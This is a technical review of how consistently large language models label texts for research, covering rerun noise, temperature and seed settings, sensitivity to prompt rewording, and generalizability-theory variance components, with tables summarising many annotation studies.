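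Evidence on how often silent updates change labels is thin. A researcher can check for them by labelling a few hundred texts twice on the same day and again at the end of the project. If the labels changed much more over the project than within the day, something other than rerun noise is probably responsible. Fang and colleagues recommend keeping detailed logs of prompts, model configurations and outputs, and considering a locally run open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The researcher can then keep the exact model, whereas a provider may withdraw a hosted one. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, point out that retirement can prevent researchers from testing an older model on a new task. It also prevents them from repeating an old task with that model.

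### How often labels change

The best-known figures, from Atil and colleagues, are now mostly out of date. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral on eight multiple-choice tasks, including logic puzzles, accounting and college mathematics. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs.

The labels changed more between runs than the scores did. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same parsed answer in all ten runs on 96.8% of the logical deduction questions but only 45.6% of the geometric shapes questions. On the mathematics questions, its median accuracy was 59%, but it answered 85% of them correctly in at least one run and only 41% correctly in every run.

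Labelling studies generally find better agreement, although the models and tasks differ too much to say why. In their abstract, Megahed and colleagues report that each of their 14 models gave identical labels in all five runs on 90–98% of articles, but their detailed results range from 76.2% to 98.4%, with five models below 90%. Invalid answers lowered the figures for two of those five, phi4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B.

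More recent studies include newer models and deliberately use higher temperatures. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, on labeling 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Each model labeled the tweets three times at temperature 1 under each of 12 task designs. The median Fleiss' kappa across reruns was 0.91. Six of the seven models averaged above 0.79, but the kappas of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, ranged from 0.19 to 0.80.

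Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, had models label texts as arguing for or against a position or, in one of the two corpora, as making no argument. They ran each prompt three times at temperature 0.6 on samples of 2,000 texts per dataset. Agreement across the three runs (Fleiss' kappa) was typically above 0.8 for models larger than Llama 8B and lower for smaller ones. They suggest that stronger models guess less often, which would mean a wider gap in probability between their top two labels. They did not rerun GPT-5.2, the most accurate model they tested, because of the cost.

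Model size only partly explains how often labels change. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times at temperature 1 on 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and counted a text as unstable if its label changed at least once. Llama 3.1 8B was again among the least stable, along with GPT-OSS-20B, while Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models were much more stable. Labels also changed more often in studies that were harder to code.

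*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) shows that easy texts can dominate an agreement figure. Relins and Birks split 2,977 UK police incident logs into 3,850 segments and looked for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. They ran a Llama 3 8B model locally, which they had fine-tuned on 10,000 labelled examples, so this was not strictly zero-shot, although the prompts contained no examples. The model first picked out relevant quotes, then graded any evidence as weak, moderate or strong.

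Relins and Birks classified 15,400 cases five times each at temperature 0.7. The most common label was "none" in 13,104 cases (85%), and all five runs nearly always agreed on those. Where the most common label was "strong", all five runs agreed in only about half to two-thirds of cases, and "moderate" was the least stable label. In response, they merged the four grades into three categories based on the pattern of the five votes.

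| Study | Models | Runs and temperature | Agreement across reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atil and colleagues | GPT-4o, eight tasks, no examples | 10 at 0 | Same parsed answer every time on 45.6–96.8% of questions |
| Megahed and colleagues | 14 models, news sentiment | 5 at 0 | Same valid label every time on 76.2–98.4% of articles |
| *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* | 12 LLM judges | 5 at 0 | Percent agreement at least 95.54% |
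| Pietroń and colleagues | Open models, argument stance | 3 at 0.6 | Fleiss' kappa typically above 0.8 for models larger than Llama 8B |
| Relins and Birks | Llama 3 8B, further trained | 5 at 0.7 | "None" nearly always unanimous; "strong" in about half to two-thirds of cases |
| *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* | Seven models, offensive tweets | 3 at 1 | Median Fleiss' kappa 0.91 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the studies used different measures and total agreement falls as runs are added. The newest OpenAI model in the table is GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released several others. Researchers using a newer model should measure its rerun noise on their own texts.

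### What temperature 0, fixed seeds and local models can secure

Setting the temperature to 0 is no longer always possible. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected the setting, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 accepted it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that the services it used for GPT-5.6 and for several Claude models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, did not accept a temperature setting. According to DeepSeek's documentation, as cited in *Wrong and More Confident*, its reasoning model accepts the parameter but ignores it. *HalluHard* (2026) notes that Google recommends leaving Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0.

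A service may also apply a setting incompletely. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0.7 repeated the same sequence of actions in more than 99% of runs. Its actions varied more only after the researchers also set top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, below 1. Anyone comparing temperatures should check that the setting has an effect, because a service that ignores it will run a "temperature 0" request at the default temperature.

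Where the software does apply temperature 0, this setting removes sampling noise but not rounding or batch effects. A near-tie also remains ambiguous. The post with Neutral at 0.46 and Oppose at 0.44 would be labelled Neutral almost every time, so its agreement across reruns would look the same as an obvious case's. Relins and Birks chose a temperature of 0.7 partly because repeated sampling shows which texts lie near the boundary.

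A fixed seed makes the software repeat the same random draws, which removes most sampling variation in a one-token label. If the software picks Oppose whenever the draw falls below 0.120, and rounding moves that threshold to 0.121, the label changes for only 0.1% of draws. Yuan and colleagues caution that differences in the order of computation can also change the sequence of random numbers, so a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same label. Some services don't accept a seed, including the Claude service in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Reusing a seed also hides the variation that a rerun is supposed to measure, so a researcher estimating rerun noise should use a new seed for each run and save the seeds so that others can repeat the runs.

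Running an open model locally gives the most control, because the researcher can fix the model file, software version, GPU and batch size, but it does not guarantee identical labels. Nine of the 14 models in the news study ran locally at temperature 0, and none of the nine gave every article the same label on every run. The most consistent, Gemma 3 27B, did so for 98.4% of articles. The study did not trace the cause. Getting identical labels may require processing the texts in the same batches each time or using batch-invariant kernels, and even then a laboratory with a different type of GPU may get a few different labels.

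## How much rewording the prompt changes labels

A model that returns nearly identical labels on every rerun may still return different ones when someone rewords the prompt. In some studies, accuracy differs by more than 20 points between prompts that seem to ask the same question, while in others rewording makes almost no difference. These results differ partly because the researchers changed different things.

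### When two prompts ask for the same thing

Two prompts are equivalent if a careful coder would give every text the same label under either one. For the invented posts about a policy, "What is the author's position?" and "Decide which position the author takes" are probably equivalent. Renaming the category Neutral to "No opinion" changes the task, because a post can express opinions without taking either side. Adding a rule that sarcasm counts as opposition also changes it. If labels change after edits like the last two, the model may simply be following the new instruction.

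Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, distinguish a prompt's informational content from its formatting, wording and framing (such as telling the model that it is a behavioural economist). Some edits are hard to classify this way. Reversing the order of the labels leaves the coding rules unchanged, but the order of options can affect people's answers in surveys. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, therefore sorted edits by whether they expected people to react to them. They classed synonyms, punctuation, capital letters, typing errors and label order as "neutral", and new label names, added definitions, emotional wording, and requests for an explanation or a confidence score as "sensitive".

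### How researchers make and check variants

A paraphrasing model produces variants quickly and stops the researcher from picking favourable ones, but its output can drift from the original meaning. Hand-written variants are easier to control but cover a narrower range, as Liu concedes about a set of prompts that one person wrote. Researchers can also switch components of a prompt on and off in every combination to see which ones matter. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Prompt?*, varied the prompt's length, whether it included definitions, whether it asked for a label or a score, and whether it asked for an explanation. An earlier version of the study, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), used 16 prompts for each task (2 × 2 × 2 × 2).

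*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) checks more thoroughly than most studies whether reworded prompts are equivalent. It studies models that score other models' answers, a task similar to text annotation. An LLM wrote four rewordings of each prompt, and human reviewers looked for changes of meaning. Three other LLMs rated the similarity of pairs of prompts at 79–84% on average. Average similarity was 0.93 out of 1 when measured with an embedding model, which turns texts into numbers so that similar texts lie close together. Three annotators then rated whether each pair required the same evaluation task, with an average rating of 76 out of 100.

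This evidence is not conclusive. One pair of prompts changes the question from whether a response is "understandable" to whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", and a response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

Embedding similarity is especially weak evidence that two prompts are equivalent. When Çelebi and Penczynski cut the theory section of one codebook to 21% of its length, its similarity to the original was still 0.80, which Subasic and colleagues treat as a common threshold for high similarity. The two studies used different embedding models, so the scales may not match exactly. In the judging study, more similar prompts did not agree more often in their scores (correlation −0.11), but nearly all the prompts had similarities between 0.92 and 0.95, which left little variation for detecting a relationship. A more direct check is to look for a text that the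 two prompts, read literally, would label differently.

### The Prompt Stability Score

Barrie and colleagues built the best-known procedure for measuring the effect of rewording. It has five steps:

1. The researcher writes a baseline prompt with a fixed ending that states the answer format, such as 0 for negative and 1 for positive.
2. The model labels the same texts 30 times with this prompt, and Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the runs.
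3. PEGASUS, a separate paraphrasing model, rewrites the part before the fixed ending ten times at each of 25 temperatures, from 0.1 to 5.0.
4. The model labels the same texts once with each variant.
5. Alpha measures agreement among the variants, separately for each paraphraser temperature.

The paraphraser's temperature controls how far the wording strays from the original prompt. It is separate from the labelling model's temperature, which stayed at 0.1. The result is a curve with one alpha value per paraphraser temperature. The low temperatures matter most because their paraphrases resemble what another researcher might write. High temperatures can produce garbled prompts, so alpha averaged over all 25 temperatures can be low even when realistic rewordings change few labels.

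Barrie and colleagues applied the procedure to six datasets with two outcomes each, using up to 500 texts per outcome and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the main model. For seven of the twelve outcomes, alpha quickly dropped below 0.8 or varied widely even at fairly low paraphraser temperatures.

| Texts | Outcomes | Unstable at low paraphraser temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets by US senators | Author's party; populist language | Neither |
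| New York Times articles | Tone of all articles; tone of short articles | Both |
| UK party manifestos | Left or right; position from 1 to 10 | Neither |
| Tweets about Donald Trump | For or against; for, against or none | Both |
| British survey answers on the most important issue | 6 categories; 12 categories | Both |
| US voter profiles | Vote, from eight facts; vote, from six facts | Only the six-fact version |

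The six-fact voter profiles leave out party and ideology, so the model has little information to work with. Some of the instability with the news prompts may come from their inconsistent instructions, which call for labeling each article positive or negative but then list neutral as a third option.

For the survey answers, alpha was high across the 30 reruns but not across the prompt variants. Removing malformed answers largely fixed this, so the rewordings had mostly disrupted the answer format. The same filtering hardly helped the six-fact voter profiles, where alpha was low even across reruns. However, filtering can also raise alpha by dropping difficult texts, if the model tends to give malformed answers to those.

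Stability also depends on the labelling model. On the four outcomes that were least stable after filtering, GPT-4o mini gave more stable labels than GPT-3.5 Turbo, except on the six-fact profiles, where it did about as badly; no model can recover information that the text doesn't contain. On the manifestos, agreement fell much faster for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model than for GPT-4o as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording.

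Producing the roughly 3.1 million labels cost about $158. A random 2% of them, costing about $3, was enough to recover the basic trends for most datasets.

### Sensitivity and consistency

Alpha summarises a whole set of texts, but a researcher repairing a prompt needs to know which texts get unstable labels. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for this. Sensitivity measures how much the predictions for a text change across rewordings of the prompt. Consistency measures how much predictions vary across rewordings for texts of the same class, so unlike sensitivity it needs reference labels.

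Suppose a researcher uses ten rewordings of a prompt to label three posts, all with the reference label Oppose. The model labels post 1 Oppose all ten times, post 2 Oppose five times and Neutral five times, and post 3 Neutral all ten times. Sensitivity is low for posts 1 and 3 and high for post 2. But posts 1 and 3 never get the same label even though they belong to the same class, which lowers consistency. The usual agreement coefficients would rate posts 1 and 3 as equally good.

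The preprint *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) gives an example of three texts about a person, one of which has high sensitivity and low consistency. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the text is hard to classify. When a text has low sensitivity but a label unlike the rest of its class, the cause may be something else, such as a misread category or a wrong reference label.

### Twenty wordings of one question

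The largest effects of wording alone come from the 20 formal and conversational prompts that Liu wrote for each dataset. On TREC, the first dataset, two models classified 500 questions by answer type: number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.8% | 6.8 points | 54.6% | 80.8% |
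| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.8% | 9.7 points | 39.2% | 75.6% |

GPT-4o mini labelled 404 questions correctly with its best prompt, which was about examining the question's meaning, and 273 with its worst, which was about what an asker would expect. The two prompts must therefore have produced different labels for at least 131 questions, or 26% of the set. Liu did not rerun any prompt, but the rerun noise seen in most labelling studies is far too small to explain this gap.

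The formal prompts were slightly more accurate on average than the conversational ones (73.7% against 69.9% for GPT-4o mini), but accuracy varied widely within each group, so a prompt's style was a poor predictor of it.

In Liu's second dataset, the models rated 1,200 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a scale from true to "pants on fire". Accuracy barely changed between prompts. Liu scored each answer by its distance from the reference rating, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.004 across the 20 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu concludes that wording matters less here because the model's factual knowledge keeps its answers stable.

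A distance score can make labels look more stable than they are because it gives partial credit for near misses. On six evenly spaced ratings, two prompts that always disagreed by one step would still score 0.8. When Liu counted only exact matches, pairs of prompts gave the same rating to between 46% and 71% of PolitiFact statements. The average pair of GPT-4o mini prompts on TREC agreed on about 71% of labels. The PolitiFact labels were therefore no more stable than the TREC labels. The 20 prompts had similar accuracy, which hid the changes in labels.

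Differences between the prompts also confound the comparison between the datasets. Liu's example prompts for PolitiFact define each rating in a sentence, while those for TREC only list the six label names. The TREC prompts therefore leave the boundary between "entity" and "description" unclear, so their wording can easily affect which label a model assigns.

### Voting across prompts

Liu's remedy is to label each text with several prompts and keep the most common label. For GPT-4o mini on TREC, the average agreement between two sets of labels rose from 0.71 with single prompts to nearly 0.9 with votes of five prompts and 0.95 with votes of ten. These figures may overstate the improvement, because two sets of ten prompts would share five on average if Liu drew them at random from the same 20.

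Suppose that 70% of reasonable wordings label a post Oppose and the other 30% label it Neutral. Two independently chosen prompts then agree on the post 58% of the time. Majority votes from two independent sets of five prompts agree 73% of the time, and votes from two sets of eleven agree 86% of the time. If the wordings split evenly between the two labels, voting does not increase agreement.

Voting picks the majority label whether or not it is correct. If the right label for that post is Neutral, a single prompt gets it wrong 70% of the time and a vote of eleven prompts gets it wrong 92% of the time. Liu also warns that voting can reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong. Liu reports an average accuracy gain of about 9% with ten prompts, but the paper's introduction, where that figure appears, also gives an accuracy range that doesn't match the detailed results.

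Voting with ten prompts costs ten times as much as labelling once, but a cheaper option may exist. Subasic and colleagues report that selective aggregation reached 86% of the robustness of using all five of their prompts, at about twice the cost of one prompt.

### Detailed instructions

Many annotation projects use prompts far longer than Liu's one-sentence questions. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rate how far current technology could automate 18,797 work tasks, on a four-level scale with written definitions. They counted tasks in the top two levels as "exposed" to automation. To test the effect of wording, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite the prompt three times. It could change words, sentence structure and the order of sections, but had to keep the numeric thresholds, allowed answers and consistency rules.

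On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the three rewordings matched the original exposed or non-exposed label for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks, so each changed the label of between 113 and 157 tasks. On the four-level rating, 96–98% of tasks stayed within one level of their original rating. Rewording will therefore affect an analysis that uses the four-level rating less than one that depends on the cut between exposed and non-exposed.

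Garg and colleagues sampled 250 tasks from each level, so agreement over the full list could be higher or lower. They also compared each rewording with the original labels without rerunning the original prompt, so some of the 11–16% of labels that changed may have changed on a rerun even with the original wording.

Çelebi and Penczynski found much smaller effects. They turned three codebooks from experimental economics into prompts. One sorts chat messages into promises and empty talk, and the other two rate how many steps of strategic reasoning a message shows. Four models from 2026 labelled the messages: GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two sizes of the open-weight Qwen 3.5. The full codebook prompts were 1,000–1,500 words long, and the minimal prompts described the categories in one line.

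Prompt content strongly affected accuracy on the two strategic reasoning tasks. GPT 5.4's accuracy rose from 47.4% with the minimal prompt to 81.3% with the full codebook on one task, and from 49.6% to 81.0% on the other. For promises, an everyday concept, it rose only from 73.2% to 74.2%. Letting the model reason before answering did not make up for missing definitions, and it lowered accuracy by 11.5 points on one task with the minimal prompt.

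Surface changes to formatting or framing mattered much less. Çelebi and Penczynski tested whether each change significantly affected accuracy (p < 0.001), and found significant effects in 30 of 84 comparisons with minimal prompts and 6 of 84 with full codebooks. The effects ran in both directions, so no format or persona was reliably better. Some framing changes also named the type of game, which was information the minimal prompts lacked, so not all 30 effects came from surface changes alone.

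They also reworded the codebooks by translating them into Turkish or German and back. Without worked examples in the prompt, this changed accuracy by less than one point for every model. For GPT 5.4, even the raw codebook, with its payment instructions and software notes for human coders, worked about as well as the cleaned version.

These results measure accuracy, which can stay level while labels change. McNemar's test, which Çelebi and Penczynski used, compares two prompts using only the messages that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If 20 messages go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the test finds no difference, although 40 labels have changed. Their data also include only messages on which two human coders agreed, which probably removes many of the ambiguous texts whose labels would change most easily. The study is good evidence that researchers gain little by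 polishing the wording of a detailed codebook, but weaker evidence that each text keeps its label.

### Changing parts of the prompt

Changing more than a prompt's wording can shift labels a lot. Atreja and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Falcon 7B on toxicity, sentiment, the stance of replies to rumours, and the framing of news. Asking for a numerical score instead of a label made all four models less accurate and less likely to answer in the required format. Shorter prompts cost less but lowered accuracy on tasks like toxicity.

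Asking the model for an explanation could cause large changes in the distribution of labels. A request added only to make labels easier to audit can therefore change a researcher's estimate of what share of posts is toxic. The 2024 version of the study found that the effects differed between models and that prompts mattered most on tasks with more than two categories. These models are now old, so the sizes of the effects may be out of date.

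### The same rewordings given to people

Human coders also react to the wording of instructions, so some change in a model's labels may be normal. Li and colleagues tested this by giving people and five open models the same prompt variants. For the models, they collected 100 answers to every combination of prompt and text at temperature 0.6, which averages out most rerun noise. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution of labels under each variant and under the original prompt, which is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they differ. For people, they recruited ten annotators per prompt and text for about a tenth of the texts in two datasets. The table shows some of their results for rating how offensive a text is.

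| Change to the prompt | Divergence, range over five models | Divergence, people | Significant change for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 | No |
| Request to be careful | 0.04–0.15 | 0.30 | No |
| Labels in capital letters | 0.11–0.45 | 0.30 | No |
| Reversed order of labels | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Added definitions of task and labels | 0.16–0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |
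| Different number of labels | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 | Yes |

The human figures are high mostly because ten answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution. Two groups of ten people would differ noticeably even with the same instructions, and changing a conjunction, which hardly anyone would notice, still gave 0.31. The variation between edits is more informative. Across both tasks, the figure's standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the models' labels depended much more on which edit the researchers made.

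On the emotion task, a misspelled label, synonyms for the labels and a request to be careful each changed people's answers significantly, too. Still, changes to capitalization or label order, which a researcher might make without thinking much about it, affected some models about as much as a real change of definition.

Subasic and colleagues ran a similar comparison with ten annotators and 650 items. Fleiss' kappa across rewordings was 0.80 for people. For five models it averaged 0.40 in the detailed results, though the paper gives 0.24 elsewhere. Rerunning the same prompt at a temperature near 0 gave the models a kappa of 0.89, so their lower agreement across rewordings comes mostly from the rewording. At temperature 0.7, rerunning the same prompt gave only 0.39, about as low as rewording it.

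The size of the gap between people and models is uncertain. Krippendorff's alpha for the same human ratings was 0.63, and alpha should nearly equal Fleiss' kappa for unordered categories. Many of the tasks also used five- or ten-point scales, where Fleiss' kappa counts a one-point difference as complete disagreement.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in their tasks, models, variants and measures, all at once.

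| Study | Models | Variants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrie and colleagues | Mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo | Machine paraphrases of short prompts | Alpha unstable for 7 of 12 outcomes |
| Liu | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B | 20 hand-written prompts | Accuracy of 54.6–80.8% for GPT-4o mini on TREC |
| Subasic and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5 | Four LLM-written rewordings | Average kappa of 0.40, against 0.89 for reruns |
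| Garg and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Three constrained rewordings of a detailed prompt | 84.3–88.7% agreement with original labels |
| Çelebi and Penczynski | GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4-nano, two Qwen 3.5 models | Back-translated codebooks | Accuracy changed by less than 1 point |

Çelebi and Penczynski argue that large effects come from vague prompts, small models or both. Their results support the role of vague prompts, since surface changes mattered far more often with one-line instructions than with full codebooks. The argument would also explain Liu's results on TREC. They suggest rewording a prompt to test whether it contains enough information. If the labels stay stable, it probably does. That seems a useful rule, but labels can also be stable because the model bases them on the meaning of the category it learned in training instead of on the codebook.

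Sensitivity to rewording also depends on the model. Llama 3.3 70B was the most robust of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, and GPT 5.4 was less sensitive to surface changes than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Subasic and colleagues argue that newer models don't solve the problem, but their evidence is that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 often disagree on summaries, which is weak evidence about whether GPT-5.1's labels stay the same when the prompt changes.

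Rewording the prompt can still change labels even with detailed prompts and recent models, as the automation ratings show. Whether technology can take over a "nontrivial share" of a task is a matter of degree, so a slight change of wording can move tasks near the threshold to either side. Messages that two coders have already agreed on include fewer such borderline cases. The economics codebooks are also unusually precise, and Çelebi and Penczynski call their setting a best case. Social scientists often work with shorter definitions, overlapping categories and messier texts, so their results may be closer to the automation ratings.

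Some of the remaining variation in results comes from how far the reworded prompts strayed from the original. The high-temperature paraphrases in the Prompt Stability Score are a stress test, and new label names can change the concept being measured, so neither shows the effect of a colleague rephrasing a sentence. The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. The PolitiFact ratings looked stable by accuracy but unstable by exact agreement.

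Because results depend so much on the task, a researcher learns more from a small test than from published averages. A few hundred texts are enough for a first look, labeled twice with the final prompt and once with each of several variants, preferably written by different colleagues from the same codebook. If the variants agree with the final prompt much less often than its two runs agree with each other, reading the texts that changed label will often show which definition is missing.

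## Separating the variation due to runs, prompts and models

A test on a few hundred texts can show that a new wording changes more labels than a rerun does. Measuring how much runs, prompts and models each contribute to the variation requires a crossed design, in which every model labels every text with every prompt at least twice. With 500 texts, two runs and eight configurations (each of four prompts paired with each of two models), that makes 8,000 labels.

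*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how small prompt changes affect whether models answer correctly, ran each question only once per prompt. It therefore treats the prompt's share of the variance as an upper bound, since that share includes any rerun noise.

### Disagreement due to wording

For unordered categories, the calculation needs only disagreement rates. Let pᵢₖ be the probability that prompt 1 gives text i the label k, and qᵢₖ the same probability for prompt 2. If the runs are independent, then for text i

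- two runs of prompt 1 disagree with probability 1 − Σₖ pᵢₖ²
- two runs of prompt 2 disagree with probability 1 − Σₖ qᵢₖ²
- one run of each disagree with probability 1 − Σₖ pᵢₖqᵢₖ.

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

½ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − qᵢₖ)²,

which is half the squared distance between the two prompts' label distributions. It is zero only when both prompts give the text the same probabilities. Its average over all texts is the disagreement due to wording.

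Runs A and B, which both used prompt 1, disagree on 5.4% of the invented posts, and runs A and C, which used different prompts, disagree on 11.4%. How much of the 11.4% is due to wording depends on how often two runs of prompt 2 would disagree, which is unknown because run C is the only run of that prompt. If they disagreed as often as runs A and B, wording would account for 6.0 percentage points. If they disagreed on 10% of posts, the average rerun disagreement for the two prompts would be 7.7%, and wording would account for 3.7 points. If they never disagreed, wording would account for 8.7 points.

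A six-point difference can also arise in different ways. The wording might switch 60 of the 1,000 posts from always Oppose to always Neutral, or the reverse, while rerun noise affects only other posts. Or it might move about 167 posts from a 20% chance of Neutral to an 80% chance, or the reverse, while no other post changes label. Both cases match the observed disagreement rates to within a tenth of a point. Several more runs of each prompt would distinguish them, because in the first case the 60 posts keep the same label in every run of a given prompt.

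The estimated variance due to wording can come out slightly negative by chance when wording has little effect. Repeating the subtraction for each of two models shows whether one is more sensitive to wording.

The six points include both a general shift towards one label and changes that affect only particular texts. Separating the two requires a fuller breakdown, which is easiest to explain for numerical ratings.

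### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variance of a set of ratings among the conditions that produced them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, November 2026) is a tutorial that applies the theory to LLM ratings. Each rating is the sum of an overall mean and eight effects, and the variance of each effect is called a variance component.

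Kishore's example uses simulated data for 120 learners of English who each wrote to a professor asking for more time. Three models rated how appropriate each request was, from 0 to 5, using four wordings of one rubric and five runs for each combination of model and wording, for a total of 7,200 ratings. Kishore generated all the data from the same sum of effects, with variances chosen in advance, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show how real models behave.

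| Component | What it reflects | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, V(t) | Differences between texts that hold across configurations | 1.089 | 0.845–1.456 |
| Prompt, V(p) | Some wordings give higher ratings overall | 0.053 | 0.016–0.996 |
| Model, V(m) | Some models give higher ratings overall | 0.077 | 0.020–4.136 |
| Text × prompt, V(tp) | Wordings rank the texts differently | 0.052 | 0.041–0.068 |
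| Text × model, V(tm) | Models rank the texts differently | 0.154 | 0.126–0.191 |
| Prompt × model, V(pm) | Wording shifts the overall level by a different amount in each model | 0.009 | 0.003–0.052 |
| Text × prompt × model, V(tpm) | The ranking depends on the particular configuration | 0.072 | 0.064–0.083 |
| Residual, V(e) | Rerun noise and anything unexplained | 0.108 | 0.104–0.112 |

The text component is the signal. How much of the rest counts as error depends on what the researcher wants to do with the ratings. If only the order of the texts matters, as when correlating ratings with another variable, a model that rates everything half a point too high does no harm. The relative error for an average over P prompts, M models and R runs per configuration is

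relative error = V(tp)/P + V(tm)/M + V(tpm)/(PM) + V(e)/(PMR).

If the level matters, as when counting texts above a cut-off, overall shifts are errors too:

absolute error = relative error + V(p)/P + V(m)/M + V(pm)/(PM).

Each error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

generalizability coefficient = V(t) / (V(t) + relative error)

dependability coefficient = V(t) / (V(t) + absolute error).

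Once a pilot has estimated the components, the researcher can put any P, M and R into the formulas to predict the coefficients before paying for the labels.

### What reruns can and cannot fix

Kishore first calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs of each configuration, as many studies do, and got values from 0.91 to 0.94. For one run of one configuration, though, the relative error is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, and the generalizability coefficient is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74.

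The two figures differ because reruns of one configuration repeat its systematic errors. If a model consistently overrates certain requests, its reruns agree on them, so alpha counts that error as signal. Counting the text × prompt, text × model and three-way components as signal gives 0.93, the median alpha.

| Prompts | Models | Runs | Ratings per text | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
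| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Five reruns of one configuration raise the coefficient only to 0.78 because they reduce just the residual variance, from 0.108 to 0.022. Even unlimited reruns would leave the coefficient just below 0.80. Two prompts on each of two models raise it to 0.88 with four calls instead of five. Four models with one prompt would do about as well (0.89), but a second wording is easier to find than a third and fourth suitable model.

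A high coefficient doesn't make the ratings valid. Kishore simulated models that all favored longer texts, adding about 0.23 points per standard deviation of length beyond what the simulated human raters gave. This shared preference enlarged the text component and so raised the coefficients. The usual checks of agreement with human raters didn't reveal it either. Kishore detected it only by regressing the difference between model and human ratings on length.

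### The classical-test-theory critique

Zhu (2026) similarly argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that resampling one prompt measures noise in the model's random draws, not the effect of phrasing. Classical test theory, the older approach to test scores, treats each score as a true value plus a single, undivided error. In a pilot, an LLM judge scored 20 answers twice and gave identical scores, which makes the reliability coefficient 1.000 however good or bad the judge is.

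Zhu proposes that the judge score every answer under several phrasings of the instruction. In a simulation of a judge whose scores never vary for a given phrasing, this design still detected the effect of phrasing, and the dependability coefficient averaged 0.865.

Zhu's other objection, that a reliability coefficient depends on how much the texts differ as well as on the judge, also applies to generalizability theory. Zhu simulated judges with the same 4.72% error rate on sets of answers that varied more or less in quality. KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes/no checklist items ranks the answers, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. In Kishore's example, halving the variance between texts would lower the single-configuration coefficient from 0.74 to 0.59, even with every source of noise unchanged. Researchers should therefore report the variance components alongside any coefficient,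 especially when comparing corpora.

Rerun reliability is still the right measure of whether a colleague with the same prompt and model would get the same labels, but not of whether a claim holds for a concept, such as hostility, that other researchers would word differently in their prompts. Zhu's evidence on phrasing is simulated, but Subasic and colleagues' judging study found the same gap in real data at a temperature near 0.

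### Variance components in real data

Few studies of real texts have crossed prompts, models and runs, but several have crossed some of the three. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures. On average, differences between calls that held across models made up 34.4% of the variance, differences in the models' overall levels made up 33.4%, and the remaining 32.2% was residual. The study ran one prompt once at temperature 0, so the residual combines differences in how the models interpreted particular calls with any rerun noise.

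The first figure is also the average dependability coefficient of a single model. Averaging all seven models raised it to 0.72 and the generalizability coefficient to 0.84.

| Measure, average of seven models | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Integrity | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Mean of all 13 measures | 0.84 | 0.72 |

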